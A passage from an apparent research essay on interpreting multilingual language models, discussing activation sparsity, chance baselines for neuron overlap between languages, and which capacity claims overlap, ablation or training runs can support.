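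Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested some of these ideas on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B in the companion study, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*. They set the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in the model's experts to zero on each pass, and the loss rose by only 2.9%. They also wrote short descriptions of neurons, which another model used to predict with 95% accuracy whether a neuron would fire on a passage rather than on random text. They accept that some neurons have several unrelated roles.

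If weak activations matter so little, counting every neuron above zero may include many that contribute almost nothing. It also raises the overlap expected by chance, which is 0.25 if 40% of neurons are active in each language but 0.04 if researchers keep only the strongest 7.8%. Weak activations can still matter, though, as the small negative values in BLOOMZ did.

The 7.8% figure does not hold for other models. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons each of 23 open models must keep to limit the rise in loss to 2.9%. Among the Gemma 3 models, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest to 21.5% in the largest, but the largest needed about twenty times as many neurons per token. If two languages each used a random set of neurons of these sizes, their overlap would be 0.23 in the smallest model and 0.12 in the largest. A smaller model could therefore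 appear to share more between languages only because it uses a larger fraction of its neurons.

This dispute is about how easily people can interpret neurons, not how much a model can learn. Even if every neuron had only one function, some functions would reduce the loss far more than others, and a count of neurons would weight them equally. It would also omit the vocabulary and the attention heads, where Trott and Rivière found possible causes of the multilingual penalty.

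### Which capacity claims overlap can support

An overlap score well above a suitable baseline can support the claim that a model does not keep two languages entirely separate, but stronger claims require other measurements.

| Claim | Evidence needed |
|---|---|
| Two languages use the same units more than chance predicts | Overlap with a matched baseline |
| The shared units do the same job in both | Swapping their activity between languages |
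| The trained model relies on them | Ablation, compared with equally large random groups |
| Adding a language uses up a certain amount of capacity | Loss of models of several sizes, trained with and without it |
| A shortage of capacity makes languages share | Overlap in models of several sizes, trained on the same text |

Ablation cannot replace training runs for measuring how much capacity a language needs, because it only shows what a trained model depends on. Removing a group of French neurons may ruin a model's French even if a model trained without those neurons would have learned French equally well.

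The compression hypothesis, which attributes the growth of overlap during training to limited capacity, belongs in the last row. "Capacity fragmentation" belongs in the row above it. To test whether a second script takes up nearly as much capacity as a second language, researchers could train models of several sizes on Hindi in Devanagari, then add either romanized Hindi or another language. If it does, both additions should raise the loss on Devanagari Hindi by similar amounts, and by less in larger models.

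NeuronMoE is based on the idea that layers with many language-specific neurons need the most new experts. Researchers could also use loss measurements to test this idea, by adding the same number of experts at different depths and comparing how much the loss falls.

Overlap might still predict how much one language slows the learning of another. The bilingual models in *ATLAS* would be a good place to check, because *ATLAS* already measured this effect. If pairs with more shared units consistently interfered less, after accounting for script and the amount of text, counting units could save some expensive training runs. Interference often differs between the two directions, so the one-sided measure of overlap would be worth testing alongside intersection over union.
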